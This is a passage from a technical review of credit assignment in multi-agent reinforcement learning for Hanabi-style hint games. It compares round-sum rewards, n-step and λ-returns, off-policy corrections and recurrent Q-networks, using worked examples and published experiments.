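The 2022 paper presents the credit-cognisant reward as new. Its review of related work covers value decomposition, learned communication, coordination graphs and Rainbow, but not PettingZoo or the PPO paper. Earlier work used the sum as an implementation detail. The 2022 paper adds a name, a general definition with consistent notation, an algorithm that includes the final round, and a direct test. Bredell and colleagues trained the same kinds of learner with and without the sum, so its effect can be measured.

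### Unrelated points in the sum

A round sum credits each reward in full to all of the last P actions, including any that did not contribute to it. When a user on the RLlib forum suggested sending the final team reward to both agents, deepgravity objected that the first agent's last action, a step to the left, did not deserve the reward.

For a single game, the objection is right. But a learner compares averages over many games, and points that would have come anyway raise the averages of all its options equally. Suppose that in a three-player game, player 0 can give player 2 either a useful hint or a useless one. Player 1 moves in between and scores a point half of the time, whatever the hint, from a card it already knows about. Player 2 then scores with probability 0.8 after the useful hint and 0.2 after the useless one. A hint scores nothing by itself, so player 0's round sum is R(2) +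 R(3), with these averages:

| | Useful hint | Useless hint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2's points only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Round sum | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Player 1's points add 0.5 to each hint's average, so the difference between the hints stays the same. Keeping these points in the sum lets the learner detect a hint that hurts player 1's own scoring. If the useful hint distracted player 1, who then scored only 30 per cent of the time, the hint's average would fall to 1.1. A learner that counted only player 2's points would miss this loss to the team.

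Summing the rewards over the round adds noise. Player 2's result has a variance of 0.16 after either hint, and player 1's adds 0.25, for a total of 0.41. For the difference between the two averages to be three standard errors, player 0 needs about 8 trials of each hint if it counts only player 2's points, and about 21 if it uses the round sum. In a five-player game with three teammates like player 1, it needs about 46 trials of each hint with the round sum.

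A Q-learner with a constant learning rate never averages out the noise completely. With α = 0.1, its estimate of each hint's value keeps fluctuating around the true average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 if only player 2's points count and about 0.15 with the round sum. These fluctuations will often reverse the order of two hints whose true values differ by 0.1, but not of two whose true values differ by 0.6.

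Only the part of the reward that the agent cannot foresee is noise. If player 0's observation shows that player 1 is certain to play a good card, player 1 earns its point every time, the averages become 1.8 and 1.2, and the variance drops back to 0.16. A more informative observation can therefore reduce the noise without changing the reward. Removing the unrelated reward can also help. In the Pursuit game, where the evaders' random moves affected the pursuers' rewards, *PettingZoo* reports that removing the random part of the reward raised the total reward by 16 per cent for PPO too, although some of that may again come from easier captures.

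The points cancel only if they are equally likely after both hints, and while the teammates are learning, that depends on when the agent tried each hint. Suppose player 1 scores 10 per cent of the time early in training and 80 per cent later. If player 0 happens to try the useful hint mostly early and the useless one mostly late, the averages are about 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 for the useful hint and 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for the useless one, so player 0 learns to prefer the useless one.

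## N-step returns when several agents act

A round sum gives each action one round of rewards directly. Later rewards reach the action only through the value estimate at the agent's next turn. An n-step return makes the number of directly counted rewards adjustable. For a single agent, it adds n rewards and then bootstraps:

R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1) R(t+n) + γ^n max Q(S(t+n), a)

The window of an n-step return is the set of moves whose rewards the return includes. With n = 1, the return is the ordinary Q-learning target. If the window runs to the end of the game, there is nothing left to estimate, so the target is the return the agent actually received, known as the Monte Carlo return.

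### What a longer window gains and costs

A longer window carries rewards back to earlier moves faster. Suppose five players take turns, each recording a pass while the others move, and a hint always lets the player just before the hinter score four moves later. Nobody else scores, all values start at 0, α = 0.1, and the learner updates once per move in order of play. The hint's value then takes 47 games to reach half its final level with n = 1, but only seven with n = 5.

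A longer window also makes the return depend less on the value estimate at its end, which is often wrong early in training. That estimate has weight γ^n, so with γ = 0.9 an error in it shrinks to 73 per cent of its size when n = 3 and to 53 per cent when n = 6.

A larger n makes the return noisier. If every move scores a point half the time, independently of the others, the variance of the discounted sum of the n rewards is 0.25 for n = 1, 0.62 for n = 3 and 0.94 for n = 6. The learner also has to wait for n rewards before it can update.

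In single-agent learning, the benefits of n-step returns have often outweighed their drawbacks. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reducing n from 16 to 1 lowered its system's aggregate score from 2.79 to 1.05, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

### Two ways of counting n

When agents take turns, "n rewards" can mean two things. Bredell and colleagues count an agent's own moves. They chain together its immediate transitions, which gives the target

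R(t+1) + γR(t+1+P) + … + γ^(n−1) R(t+1+(n−1)P) + γ^n max Q(S(t+1+(n−1)P, i), a)

Consecutive terms are a full round apart, so the sum skips every reward that arrives on a teammate's move. Hu and Foerster count every player's moves as steps, and players who are waiting record a pass. Their target adds consecutive rewards, as in the single-agent formula, and bootstraps from S(t+n, i).

Suppose three agents discount by γ = 0.9, and the first six rewards, R(1) to R(6), are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Agent 0 acts at moves 0 and 3 and scores nothing itself, like a player who only gives hints. Its teammates score three points. For agent 0's first move, the three targets are:

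| Target | Rewards it adds | Their sum | Bootstraps from | Weight of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round sum | R(1) + R(2) + R(3) | 1 | S(3, 0) | 0.9 |
| Own-move return, n = 2 | R(1) + γR(4) | 0 | S(4, 0) | 0.81 |
| All-move return, n = 3 | R(1) + γR(2) + γ²R(3) | 0.9 | S(3, 0) | 0.729 |

A larger n would not help the own-move return. Agent 0 never scores on its own turns, so the rewards sum to 0 however many of those turns the return covers. The return also bootstraps from S(4, 0), where agent 0 cannot act, so it relies on untrained values, as immediate transitions do.

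Counting by turns is not itself the mistake. An agent can add up whole round sums over several of its turns:

C(t+1) + γC(t+1+P) + … + γ^(n−1) C(t+1+(n−1)P) + γ^n max Q(S(t+nP, i), a)

With n = 2, the return for agent 0's first move includes rewards of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and bootstraps from S(6, 0), where agent 0 is about to act. The all-move return needs n = 6 to reach equally far, and its discounted rewards are 0.9 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵, or about 2.15. Both returns include all three of the teammates' points.

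### When the all-move return equals the round sum

If every agent acts once per round, the all-move return with n = P adds the same rewards as the round sum and bootstraps from the same observation, so the two targets are identical when γ = 1. With a smaller γ, they differ only because the all-move return discounts once per move and the round sum discounts once per round, which accounts for the difference between 0.9 and 1 in the example.

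The round sum is a special case of the all-move n-step return, with n equal to the number of players P and no discounting inside the round, so there is no n to tune. Bredell and colleagues present it as a different concept from n-step bootstrapping, and it does differ from the own-move return they compared it with.

In practice, the methods differ in their choice of other lengths. An all-move return can stop in the middle of a round if the agent has trained values for the observations at which it waits. In a four-player game with n = 3, for example, agent 0's window covers R(1) to R(3). If agent 0 hints to player 3, the resulting point is R(4), just outside the window, and the hint receives credit for it only after the value of passing at S(3, 0) has risen. Hu and Foerster do not state their n, so it is unclear whether their windows covered a full round in the larger games.

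### Averaging over window lengths

A learner can average over all n-step returns instead of choosing one n. The λ-return weights the n-step return by (1 − λ)λ^(n−1), where λ lies between 0 and 1, so each return gets λ times the weight of the one before. At λ = 0 only the one-step return remains, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the full average requires waiting until the end of the episode. Truncated versions stop at m steps and give the m-step return all the remaining weight, λ^(m−1). With λ = 0.5 and m = 3, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If all value estimates are 0, agent 0's first move in the example then gets 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.45.

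A program can compute these averages by working backwards from the end of the stored sequence, as *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) does for Q-learning. Writing G(t) for the λ-return at move t, each step is

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ[ λG(t+1) + (1 − λ) max Q(S(t+1), a) ]

A λ-return is a weighted average of n-step returns. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.7, it shrinks errors in the value estimates by about as much as a single three-step return. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when an average and a single n-step return shrink errors equally, the average has lower variance and needs fewer samples to converge. The proof covers one agent learning to predict returns and makes assumptions about how the noise accumulates.

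PPO and similar methods use the same idea under the name generalised advantage estimation, or GAE. An advantage is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average result from the same history. GAE starts from one-step errors of a learned value function V,

δ(t) = R(t+1) + γV(h(t+1)) − V(h(t))

where h(t) is the history at move t, and estimates the advantage as δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) and so on. According to *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2026), which studies cooperation with unfamiliar teammates, λ = 1 gives an unbiased estimate with high variance.

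Like n, λ can apply to an agent's own turns or to all moves, and the same value gives a different window in each case. With λ = 0.8, the average window is five steps, which in a five-player game is one round if the steps are moves and five rounds if they are the agent's own turns. With P players, a λ per move becomes λ^P per round, so 0.8 per move is about 0.33 per round in this game.

Whether steps are counted over all moves or only over an agent's own turns matters most for credit within a round. The λ-return averages n-step returns, and a reward that arrives k steps late is included only in those long enough to reach it, whose combined weight is λ^k. If steps are counted over all moves and λ = 0.8, a point scored four moves after a hint therefore counts directly with weight 0.41, before discounting. The rest of the credit must come through value estimates at the observations where the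 hinter was waiting. If steps are counted over the hinter's own turns and each reward is the sum over a round, the whole point counts directly.

Averaging over windows that end at any player's move is reasonable if the program stores the observations an agent receives while waiting and trains values for them. Good values there can shorten the window and filter out some of the noise from teammates' unrelated points. But in a long five-player game with λ = 0.8, 88 per cent of the weight falls on windows that end while the agent is waiting, so poor values there make the estimate much worse. The PPO agents for Hanabi that drop their waiting steps have no such values, so they average only over windows that end on their own turns. Their shortest window, at λ = 0, spans a full round.

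### Exploratory moves inside the window

A Q-learner estimates the value of its best play from experience that includes random exploratory moves and moves by older policies. This is off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy from data that another produced. The one-step target handles it well for a single agent because it evaluates the action taken and then uses the maximum value over next actions, whatever the agent actually did next. A longer window includes rewards that followed from the agent's later actions, good or bad, and the maximum replaces only the action at the end of the window. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for n greater than 1 it is not clear which policy's values n-step Q-learning estimates.

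*Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the error when both policies are deterministic. In this notation, the target falls short by the sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of

γ^k [ Q(S(t+k), best action) − Q(S(t+k), action taken) ]

Each later move in the window lowers the target by the discounted value that move gave up. In the example, suppose agent 2 made a random move at move 2 that was worth 0.3 to the team when its best move was worth 0.8. Agent 0's three-step target is then too low by 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.4, although agent 0 did nothing wrong.

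In a window of one round, every move after the first belongs to a teammate. With five players who each explore with probability 0.1, at least one of those four moves is exploratory 34 per cent of the time. Over two rounds, at least one of the nine moves after the first is exploratory 61 per cent of the time.

An independent learner cannot avoid the problem by setting n = 1 because, as Hu and Foerster note, the maximum in its target does not correct for other agents' exploration. The value of passing still averages over whatever the teammates did, including their random moves.

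Many single-agent systems ignore the error. According to *Skill or Luck?* (2024), this can work when individual actions barely affect the return, because a few bad ones in the window then hardly matter. But individual actions matter in hint games. In the three-card game, for example, a partner who ignores a hint and plays at random usually loses the only point available.

Old data causes the same mismatch, and here single-agent and team results differ. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that uncorrected n-step returns helped single agents make use of larger replay buffers, and improved even agents that learned only from another agent's recorded experience. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that learning in StarCraft combat tasks was more stable with a buffer of 5,000 episodes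 than with one of 20,000. One explanation in the paper is that experience goes out of date faster in a team.

### Correcting the window

The classical correction is importance sampling, which multiplies everything after a move by the ratio ρ = π/μ. Here π is the probability of that move under the policy the agent wants to evaluate, and μ is its probability under the policy that produced the data. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton write the target recursively as

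G(t) = R(t+1) + γρ(t+1) G(t+1)

If the policy being evaluated always takes the best action, the ratio is 1/μ for that action and 0 for any other. With ten actions and exploration of 0.1, the best action has μ = 0.91 and a ratio of about 1.1. At the start of training, when all moves are random, its ratio is 10. The product of the ratios over four teammates' moves is then 10,000 in one window out of 10,000 and 0 in the rest, so the estimate is right on average but almost useless because it is so noisy.

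*Retrace* limits the noise by capping each ratio at 1. Where the cap or a ratio below 1 removes part of the target, it fills the gap with the learner's value estimates:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ[ c G(t+1) + Σ π(a) Q(S(t+1), a) − c Q(S(t+1), A(t+1)) ], with c = min(1, ρ(t+1))

The sum runs over the actions a available at move t+1. Another method, Tree Backup, uses π in place of a capped ratio, so it does not need to know μ. *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) uses Tree Backup for that reason. When π always takes the best action, both methods count rewards while the players make their best moves, then stop at the first other move and bootstrap from the best move available there.

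In the example, this rule stops at agent 2's random move, so agent 0's target becomes 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.8, or about 1.55. Without the correction, it would be about 1.14.

The rule requires an estimate of the value to the team of agent 2's alternatives, which an independent learner doesn't have. If agent 0 applies the formulas to its own records, nothing changes, because "pass" has probability 1 under both policies, so every ratio for a waiting move is 1. Correcting for teammates therefore requires shared information during training, such as a joint value function.

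When agents share information, the ratios are easier to compute if they take turns. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025) applies the capped ratio to a team value, with μ as the product of all the agents' probabilities. When all agents move at once, the ratio for one step can have as many uncertain factors as there are agents. Hu and colleagues call such ratios difficult to calculate in multi-agent learning. In a turn-based game, the waiting agents contribute factors of 1, so each move adds only the acting agent's ratio.

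The drawback is that the window often stops early. With ten actions and exploration of 0.1, a window reaches the fourth move after a hint 69 per cent of the time, but with exploration of 0.5 it does so only 9 per cent of the time. The correction therefore slows credit most when the team still has to discover that hints work. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) describes the same tradeoff for single agents, where Retrace converges to the right values but does so slowly, and uncorrected returns often do better on hard tasks. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019) proposes an adjustable version of Retrace that learned as fast as uncorrected returns in the paper's tests, with less bias.

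Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton found that a careless correction can be worse than none. They trained agents on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, and ran each agent 100 times. Over training, one-step Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that bootstraps from the next action taken, averaged a return of −829 with importance sampling and −309 without it (higher is better). The corrected version did better over the first 50 episodes, though. Increasing n helped every method they tried.

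### Tests with teams

Hu and colleagues added λ-returns to QMIX, a method that combines the agents' values into a team value. They used Peng's Q(λ), an uncorrected form. The returns sped up learning, but λ = 0.9 made learning worse. Hu and colleagues recommend small values of λ, and their best result on one of the hardest maps used λ = 0.3.

More recent work complicates that advice. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* introduces PQN, a Q-learner that plays many games in parallel and learns from fresh experience without a large replay buffer. Its team version used λ = 0.85 on SMAX, a fast simulation modelled on the StarCraft tasks, where it beat QMIX, and λ = 0.5 on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The higher λ may have been safe because the data were fresh, so the teammates' moves in each window came from nearly current policies. However, the two sets of experiments differ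 in other ways, and neither isolates this cause.

In two-player Hanabi, the same method updated after every step, without multi-step returns, and averaged about 24 out of 25 points. The agents learned a joint value and trained for 10 billion steps. A long window can speed up learning, but a team with a joint value and enough experience can do without one.

*Shapley Machine* (2025) uses cooperative game theory to derive a rule for choosing the window, again for teams with unfamiliar members. It concludes that the number of n-step returns in a truncated average should grow with the number of agents. Turn-taking gives a simpler reason to do this, since a window needs at least P moves to include every teammate's reply.

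Language-model training often uses the longest possible return. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains language models by self-play in strategic games, credits each turn with the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, without bootstrapping. To limit the noise, it normalises these sums separately for each player's role, because the first player's expected return may differ from the second's.

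No λ has yet been shown to work well everywhere. In *MINT* (2026), a single-agent study, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the return by 12.9 per cent on one simulated robot and raised it by 3.5 per cent on another, with overlapping ranges across runs. In teams that take turns, the reach of λ or n also depends on the unit used to count steps, so a value copied from a two-player game has a different reach in a five-player one.

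## Experiments comparing round sums, n-step returns and recurrent networks

Bredell and colleagues tested these targets most directly in the 2022 paper that introduced the credit-cognisant reward. They compared round sums with an n-step return and with recurrent networks, first in the three-card hint game and then in a reduced version of Hanabi. Round sums did much better in every comparison, partly because the baselines were weak.

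### The three-card game

For the hint game, Bredell and colleagues stored the values in lookup tables. They ran plain independent Q-learning, which stores immediate transitions, and the same learner with round sums, 50 times each. Both reached the perfect score of 1 within 25,000 training games, but the plain learner took much longer. After 100,000 training games, they tested each learner on 1,000 more and counted the moves. The learners with round sums had settled on the two-move solution, a hint followed by a play, while the plain learners had not and took more moves per game. The score doesn't reflect this difference because a team can exchange any number of hints before playing the right card and still score 1.

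The two learners were also tuned separately. The plain learner used a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, and the learner with round sums used 0.01 and 0.5. Larger updates therefore can't explain why the learner with round sums learned faster. Its lower discount factor may partly explain why it found the shorter solution. With round sums, a correct first hint has a value of 1 at any γ, because the partner scores in the same round. If the players trade hints first and the first player scores on its second turn, its opening hint has a value of only γ. This delay therefore lowers the value by 0.5 at γ = 0.5, but by only 0.1 at γ = 0.9.

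### Colourless Hanabi

Colourless Hanabi is a two-player game with a single stack. The deck has 20 cards: six 1s, four each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and two 5s. Each player holds five cards. As in full Hanabi, the players see only each other's cards and share eight hint tokens and three lives, but a hint can name only a rank. The game ends when the stack reaches 5, the team loses its last life or the deck runs out. The score is the height of the stack.

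When cards have no colours, a rank hint fully identifies a card. A player who knows it holds a 3 can see from the stack whether to play it, so the team needs no convention beyond the literal meaning of a hint.

Bredell and colleagues trained five kinds of deep Q-learner for 100,000 games each, with 20 runs per kind. The two players shared a network. The settings were chosen beforehand in sweeps of 10 runs of 50,000 games. The table gives the results over 1,000 evaluation games, with move counts converted to averages per game. Plays include misplays, which are cards that did not fit on the stack.

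| Learner | γ | Mean score (of 5) | Perfect games | Hints | Plays | Misplays | Discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 0.7 | 0.882 | 0% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| With n-step return (n = 2) | 0.3 | 2.325 | 0% | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 8.4 |
| With round sums | 0.5 | 4.975 | 98.1% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 1.3 |
| Recurrent | 0.5 | 3.556 | 19.7% | 1.2 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Recurrent with round sums | 0.1 | 4.938 | 95.7% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

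For reference, they also wrote a rule-based player, the "oracle", that hints at a card and has its partner play it on the next move. With a perfectly distributed deck, it finishes in 10 moves (five hints and five plays).

### How the agents played

Plain deep Q-learning failed. Its average score never rose above 1 and declined as training went on. The agents mostly discarded, and because only ten cards remain after the deal, the deck usually ran out before they had built anything. By a rough calculation, two players who played a random card on every turn would average about one point before losing their third life, so these agents did slightly worse.

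Untrained values at off-turn observations explain only part of this. If those values stayed at 0, the agents would play cards constantly, because only a play can earn an immediate point and Bredell and colleagues mention no penalty for a misplay beyond the lost life. A more likely cause is that the network's estimates for off-turn observations were wrong in ways that no update corrected, and γ = 0.7 gave those errors a large weight in every target.

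Agents trained with n-step returns played more carefully. About 93 per cent of their plays succeeded, compared with 68 per cent for plain deep Q-learning. They also hinted twice as often, so they had probably learned to act on hints. But they played only 2.5 cards per game and spent most of their turns discarding.

The recurrent agents' behavior was closest to what learning from immediate transitions should produce. They played nearly six cards per game but gave barely more than one hint, so they had learned that playing can score but not that hinting helps. Bredell and colleagues observed that these agents often played cards at random and became cautious only when few lives were left.

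This recklessness cost them little under the scoring used here. They averaged about 2.5 misplays per game, and no game can have more than three, so the team must have lost its last life in at least about half of the games. The average score still roughly equals the number of successful plays, so a team evidently kept its points after losing its last life. Under Hanabi's published rules those games would have scored 0, and the recurrent agents' average would have been much lower. (The two figures do not match exactly: the reported share of misplays implies an average of 3.43, not 3.556. For the other four learners they agree.)

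With round sums, the feed-forward agents, which have no memory, played almost like the oracle, with about one hint per play and only 33 misplays in 1,000 games. The recurrent agents with round sums gave about two hints for every three plays, and their perfect games took 9.78 moves on average, fewer than the oracle's 10. The oracle's 10 moves is not the minimum because it gives a hint for every play, while one hint can identify several cards and a team with three lives can risk an occasional guess.

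The difference between 98.1 and 95.7 per cent is too small to rank the two versions with round sums. Sampling error over 1,000 games is below one percentage point, but the table doesn't show the variation between training runs. The learning curves, which cover 20 runs, are better evidence. The feed-forward version converged faster and varied less, and the recurrent version eventually reached a similar level.

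Memory also helped little in this game. A network without memory could play 99 per cent of its cards correctly only if its input already recorded the hints it had received. The experiment therefore shows that a recurrent network doesn't make up for missing credit, but not whether memory helps agents that must remember earlier hints.

### Several changes at once

Adding round sums to the baseline includes the partner's reply in the reward and moves the next observation from just after the agent's own move to its next turn. Bredell and colleagues always made both changes together, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Either could have made a large difference, since the baseline bootstraps from observations at which the agent never acts.

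The comparison with the n-step agent does not separate the two effects either, because that agent's return counts only rewards from its own moves and so misses any reward from the partner's reply to a hint. The experiment therefore shows only that round sums beat a return that leaves out the partner's rewards, not that they beat n-step returns in general.

The recurrent baseline was also limited. It was trained on only two consecutive steps at a time (an unrolled length of 2), which gives a network little training in keeping information for longer. Hu and Foerster instead trained on whole games of full Hanabi, with two recurrent layers of 512 units.

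The discount factors also differ, ranging from 0.1 to 0.7 in colourless Hanabi. Tuning γ separately is a reasonable way to find each method's best agents, since all are judged by the same undiscounted score, but it leaves unclear how much of the gap between two methods comes from γ. With γ = 0.3, the n-step agent weighted its second reward by 0.3 and the value estimate at the end of its window by only 0.09, so it learned mainly from its own next point.

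With round sums and γ = 0.1, the lowest value, the recurrent agents still won 95.7 per cent of their games, although a point in the next round had only a tenth of the weight of a point in the current one. Colourless Hanabi therefore requires very little planning beyond the current round. A hint leads to a point when the partner plays the card on the next move, and a round sum in a two-player game covers exactly that delay. The experiment did not test the longer delays in larger teams, or hints that lead to points only after several rounds.

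### An ablation that would separate the causes

For two players, an ablation (an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time) with five versions of the learner would be enough to separate the effect of the reward from that of the next observation. The last column shows the value each version would give a correct hint in the three-card game, assuming the partner always acts on the hint, observations mark whose turn it is, and all values start at 0.

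| Version | Reward in the target | Bootstraps from | In the 2022 test | Value of the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate transition | R(t+1) | S(t+1, i) | Yes | 0 |
| New observation only | R(t+1) | S(t+2, i) | No | 0 |
| New reward only | R(t+1) + R(t+2) | S(t+1, i) | No | 1 |
| Round sum | R(t+1) + R(t+2) | S(t+2, i) | Yes | 1 |
| All-move return, n = 2 | R(t+1) + γR(t+2) | S(t+2, i) | No | γ |

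In the three-card game, the new reward accounts for the whole improvement. The new observation contributes nothing because the game ends before the hinter's next turn, so this game cannot show whether the observation matters.

In colourless Hanabi, a hint can help the player who gives it score later, because the players build the same stack. Suppose the stack is empty, player 0 holds a 2 and knows it, and its partner holds a 1. If player 0 hints at the 1 and the partner plays it, player 0 can play the 2 on its next turn. A learner that counts only its own points but bootstraps from its own next turn would credit the hint with some of the value of that 2. It would still undervalue hints, but it might do much better than the published baseline's 0.882.

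Changing only the reward could cause the opposite problem by counting the partner's next point twice in the target. This happens if the network gives sensible estimates for observations just after the agent's own move, because those estimates already include that point. The agents might then overvalue hints. The last two versions in the table differ only in whether γ applies within the round, so comparing them would measure the effect of not discounting rewards within the round.

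Each version should run at the same set of discount factors, with all results reported, so that tuning doesn't affect the comparison. Five versions at five values of γ, with 20 runs each, make 500 runs of a small game. Repeating the best versions with three, four and five players would show whether their advantage holds with longer waits and noisier sums. Testing the recurrent networks would also require a version trained on whole games and an input that omits past hints, so that the agents have to remember them.

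### Later work and other small versions of Hanabi

No independent replication of the 2022 experiments appears to have been published. The clearest later use of the round sum is by the same researchers. They had presented it as a new method in 2022, but in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman, 2024) they made it part of their baseline independent Q-learner. They call it the "forward accumulated reward" there and credit it to the researchers who applied PPO to Hanabi.

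That paper also reports results for this baseline in a harder game, Small Hanabi, a reduced version with a maximum score of 10. Deep Q-learning averaged about 5 points and Rainbow 7.6. Deep Q-learning with round sums had won nearly every game of colourless Hanabi. Crediting the partner's reply is therefore not enough when the game has colours as well as ranks and a single hint no longer tells a player everything about a card.

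*Reinforcement Learning for Hanabi* (Cohen and France, 2025) compared Q-learning with several forms of Sarsa, including n-step versions with n = 1, 2 and 8. Among the neural-network agents, pairs using two-step Sarsa scored highest and pairs using Q-learning came second. But players received a reward directly for a hint that singled out a playable card, without waiting for their partner to score. This makes credit easy to assign but requires the designers to know in advance which hints are good. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a longer return carries credit from one player to another.

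Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022), in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?*, simplified Hanabi in a different way, by letting two players see their own cards. Hints then give no useful information and only use up tokens, so no learner needs to credit them. The best of their three methods, a basic policy-gradient algorithm with a learned value function, averaged 23.72 out of 25 over 5,000 test games and got a perfect score in 44.5 per cent of them. PPO averaged 20.66 and got a perfect score in 13.5 per cent. Some deals cannot be won even with perfect play, but the large gaps between methods show that part of the difficulty of Hanabi is unrelated to crediting hints. Early in training, for example, the agents successfully played about five cards per game but still scored 0 because they kept losing all three lives.

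In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can play with unfamiliar partners in a small version of the game with three colours and three ranks, for two and four players. They trained ten agents with independent PPO and ten with a variant in which each agent practises against an adversary that lowers its reward while staying close to its partner's policy. They then paired agents from separate training runs for 50 games per pair. The independent PPO agents' scores dropped sharply from those they got with their training partners, while the other group's scores dropped less.

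Bredell and colleagues tested their agents only with copies of themselves, since both players used the same network. In colourless Hanabi the agents might still do well with an unfamiliar partner, because a hint about rank gives the partner all the information it needs. This is more doubtful for the recurrent agents with round sums, which gave fewer hints than they made plays. If they inferred some playable cards from a habit of their shared network, a partner from another run might not follow it.

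## Hidden information and partners who explore while they learn

Summing rewards over a round credits a hint with every reward that arrives before the hinter's next turn, and a longer return also credits it with later rewards. The value the agent learns for the hint can still be wrong. If the agent's input omits something it saw earlier, situations that should have different values get the same one. Its partners also change as they learn and make random moves to explore, so its records describe behavior that will differ from its partners' later behavior. The random moves also make the partners' actions harder to interpret.

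### One observation, several histories

In a three-player version of the three-card game, player 0 points at the matching card in player 2's hand, player 1 has to pass, and player 2 then plays a card. If player 2 observes only the latest action, which is player 1's pass, it sees the same thing whichever card player 0 pointed at, so it can store only one value for each play. Playing the left card scores 1 if player 0 pointed at it and 0 otherwise, and the same holds for the other two cards. If player 0 points at each card equally often, every play has a learned value of 1/3.

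For an action that ends the game, the value a memoryless learner arrives at is

Q(o, a) = Σ P(h | o) Q(h, a)

The sum runs over the histories h that end in observation o, and P(h | o) is each history's share of the training data, which depends on what the teammates did. If the left card was the correct one to play in 60 per cent of the training games, playing left would have a value of 0.6, which is wrong after every one of the three hints.

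Assigning rewards more carefully doesn't help here. Player 0's round sum includes player 2's point and correctly values the hint at 1/3, because a hint is worth no more than a blind guess when the receiver can't remember it. If player 2 could tell the three histories apart, playing the card that player 0 pointed at would be worth 1, and so would the hint.

The exact solution is to give the agent its whole history instead of only the latest observation. Many programs include only the observations in that history, not the agent's own actions. According to Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observations alone are enough for deterministic policies but may not be for random ones. An agent that explores acts partly at random, so it cannot always infer its past actions from its observations unless they include its own last action.

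### Recurrent Q-networks

A table with a row for every history is impractical in long games. A recurrent network instead compresses the history into a fixed-size memory m(t):

m(t) = f( m(t−1), o(t) )

Here f is a learned function and o(t) is the new observation. A recurrent Q-network estimates the action values from m(t), so the same observation can have different action values after different histories. In the example, the memory after player 0's hint is different for each of the three cards, and player 2 still has that memory one move later.

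Amato's pseudocode trains such a network as follows:

1. The agent plays a game, and the program stores the whole sequence of observations, actions and rewards.
2. The program draws a stored game, resets the memory and feeds in the observations in their original order.
3. At each step it computes a target with an older copy of the network and adjusts the weights towards it.
4. After every C games it replaces the older copy with the current network.

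The order of the steps matters because the network's memory at any step depends on all the earlier steps. Many programs save time by training on short windows, such as ten steps. In a five-player game where each agent records a pass while others move, ten steps contain only two of an agent's own decisions. Training on that window cannot teach the network to keep a hint for three rounds, which take 15 steps.

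A training window that starts in the middle of a game also needs an initial memory for the network. An empty memory omits everything that happened before the window, while a memory stored with the window was computed with older weights and may not match the current network. Training on whole games, as Hu and Foerster did, avoids both problems because an empty memory is always correct at the start of a game.

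The choice of windows can also underrepresent the end of the game, when cooperative tasks often give their reward. If a game lasts ten steps and every four-step window has to fit inside it, a step in the middle falls in four windows, but the last step falls in only one. Omidshafiei, Pazis and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, let windows start before the first step or run past the last one and ignored the empty part, so that every step was equally likely to appear. They found this especially important for learning quickly when the only reward comes at the end.

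### Observations on other agents' turns

Hu and Foerster's players ran their networks even on the moves when they could only pass. If each observation shows only the latest action, a player in a five-player game who didn't run its network on those moves would see the previous player's action but miss the other three, which might include a hint.

An agent can keep its memory up to date without learning a value at every step. A program can feed all the observations through the network but compute targets only for the agent's own turns, using the total reward from each round as the reward. If the agent's next observation lists all the moves since its last turn, the network needs only one step per round.

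### Averaging over a partner's mistakes

An independent Q-learner doesn't see why a reward arrived. Amato shows that its values settle on an average over whatever its teammates did during training. For agent i,

Q(h, a) = Σ P̂(H, A | h, a) [ R + γ Σ P̂(o | H, A) max Q(h′, a′) ]

H stands for the histories of all the agents and A for their joint action. P̂(H, A | h, a) is the fraction of the time, in agent i's experience of taking action a after history h, that the other agents had the histories in H and chose the actions in A. P̂(o | H, A) is the observed frequency of o as agent i's next observation, given H and A. h′ is agent i's history at the next step.

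Suppose a hint is worth 1 if the partner responds correctly and 0 otherwise. The partner has learned the right response but still explores with ε = 0.3 over six actions. Because a random move is sometimes the right one, it responds correctly with probability 0.7 + 0.3/6 = 0.75, so the hint's value is 0.75. A hinter with a safe option worth 0.8 will prefer that option, although the two players would score 1 with the hint once they stopped exploring. If two such partners both had to respond correctly in turn, the hint's value would be 0.75², or about 0.56.

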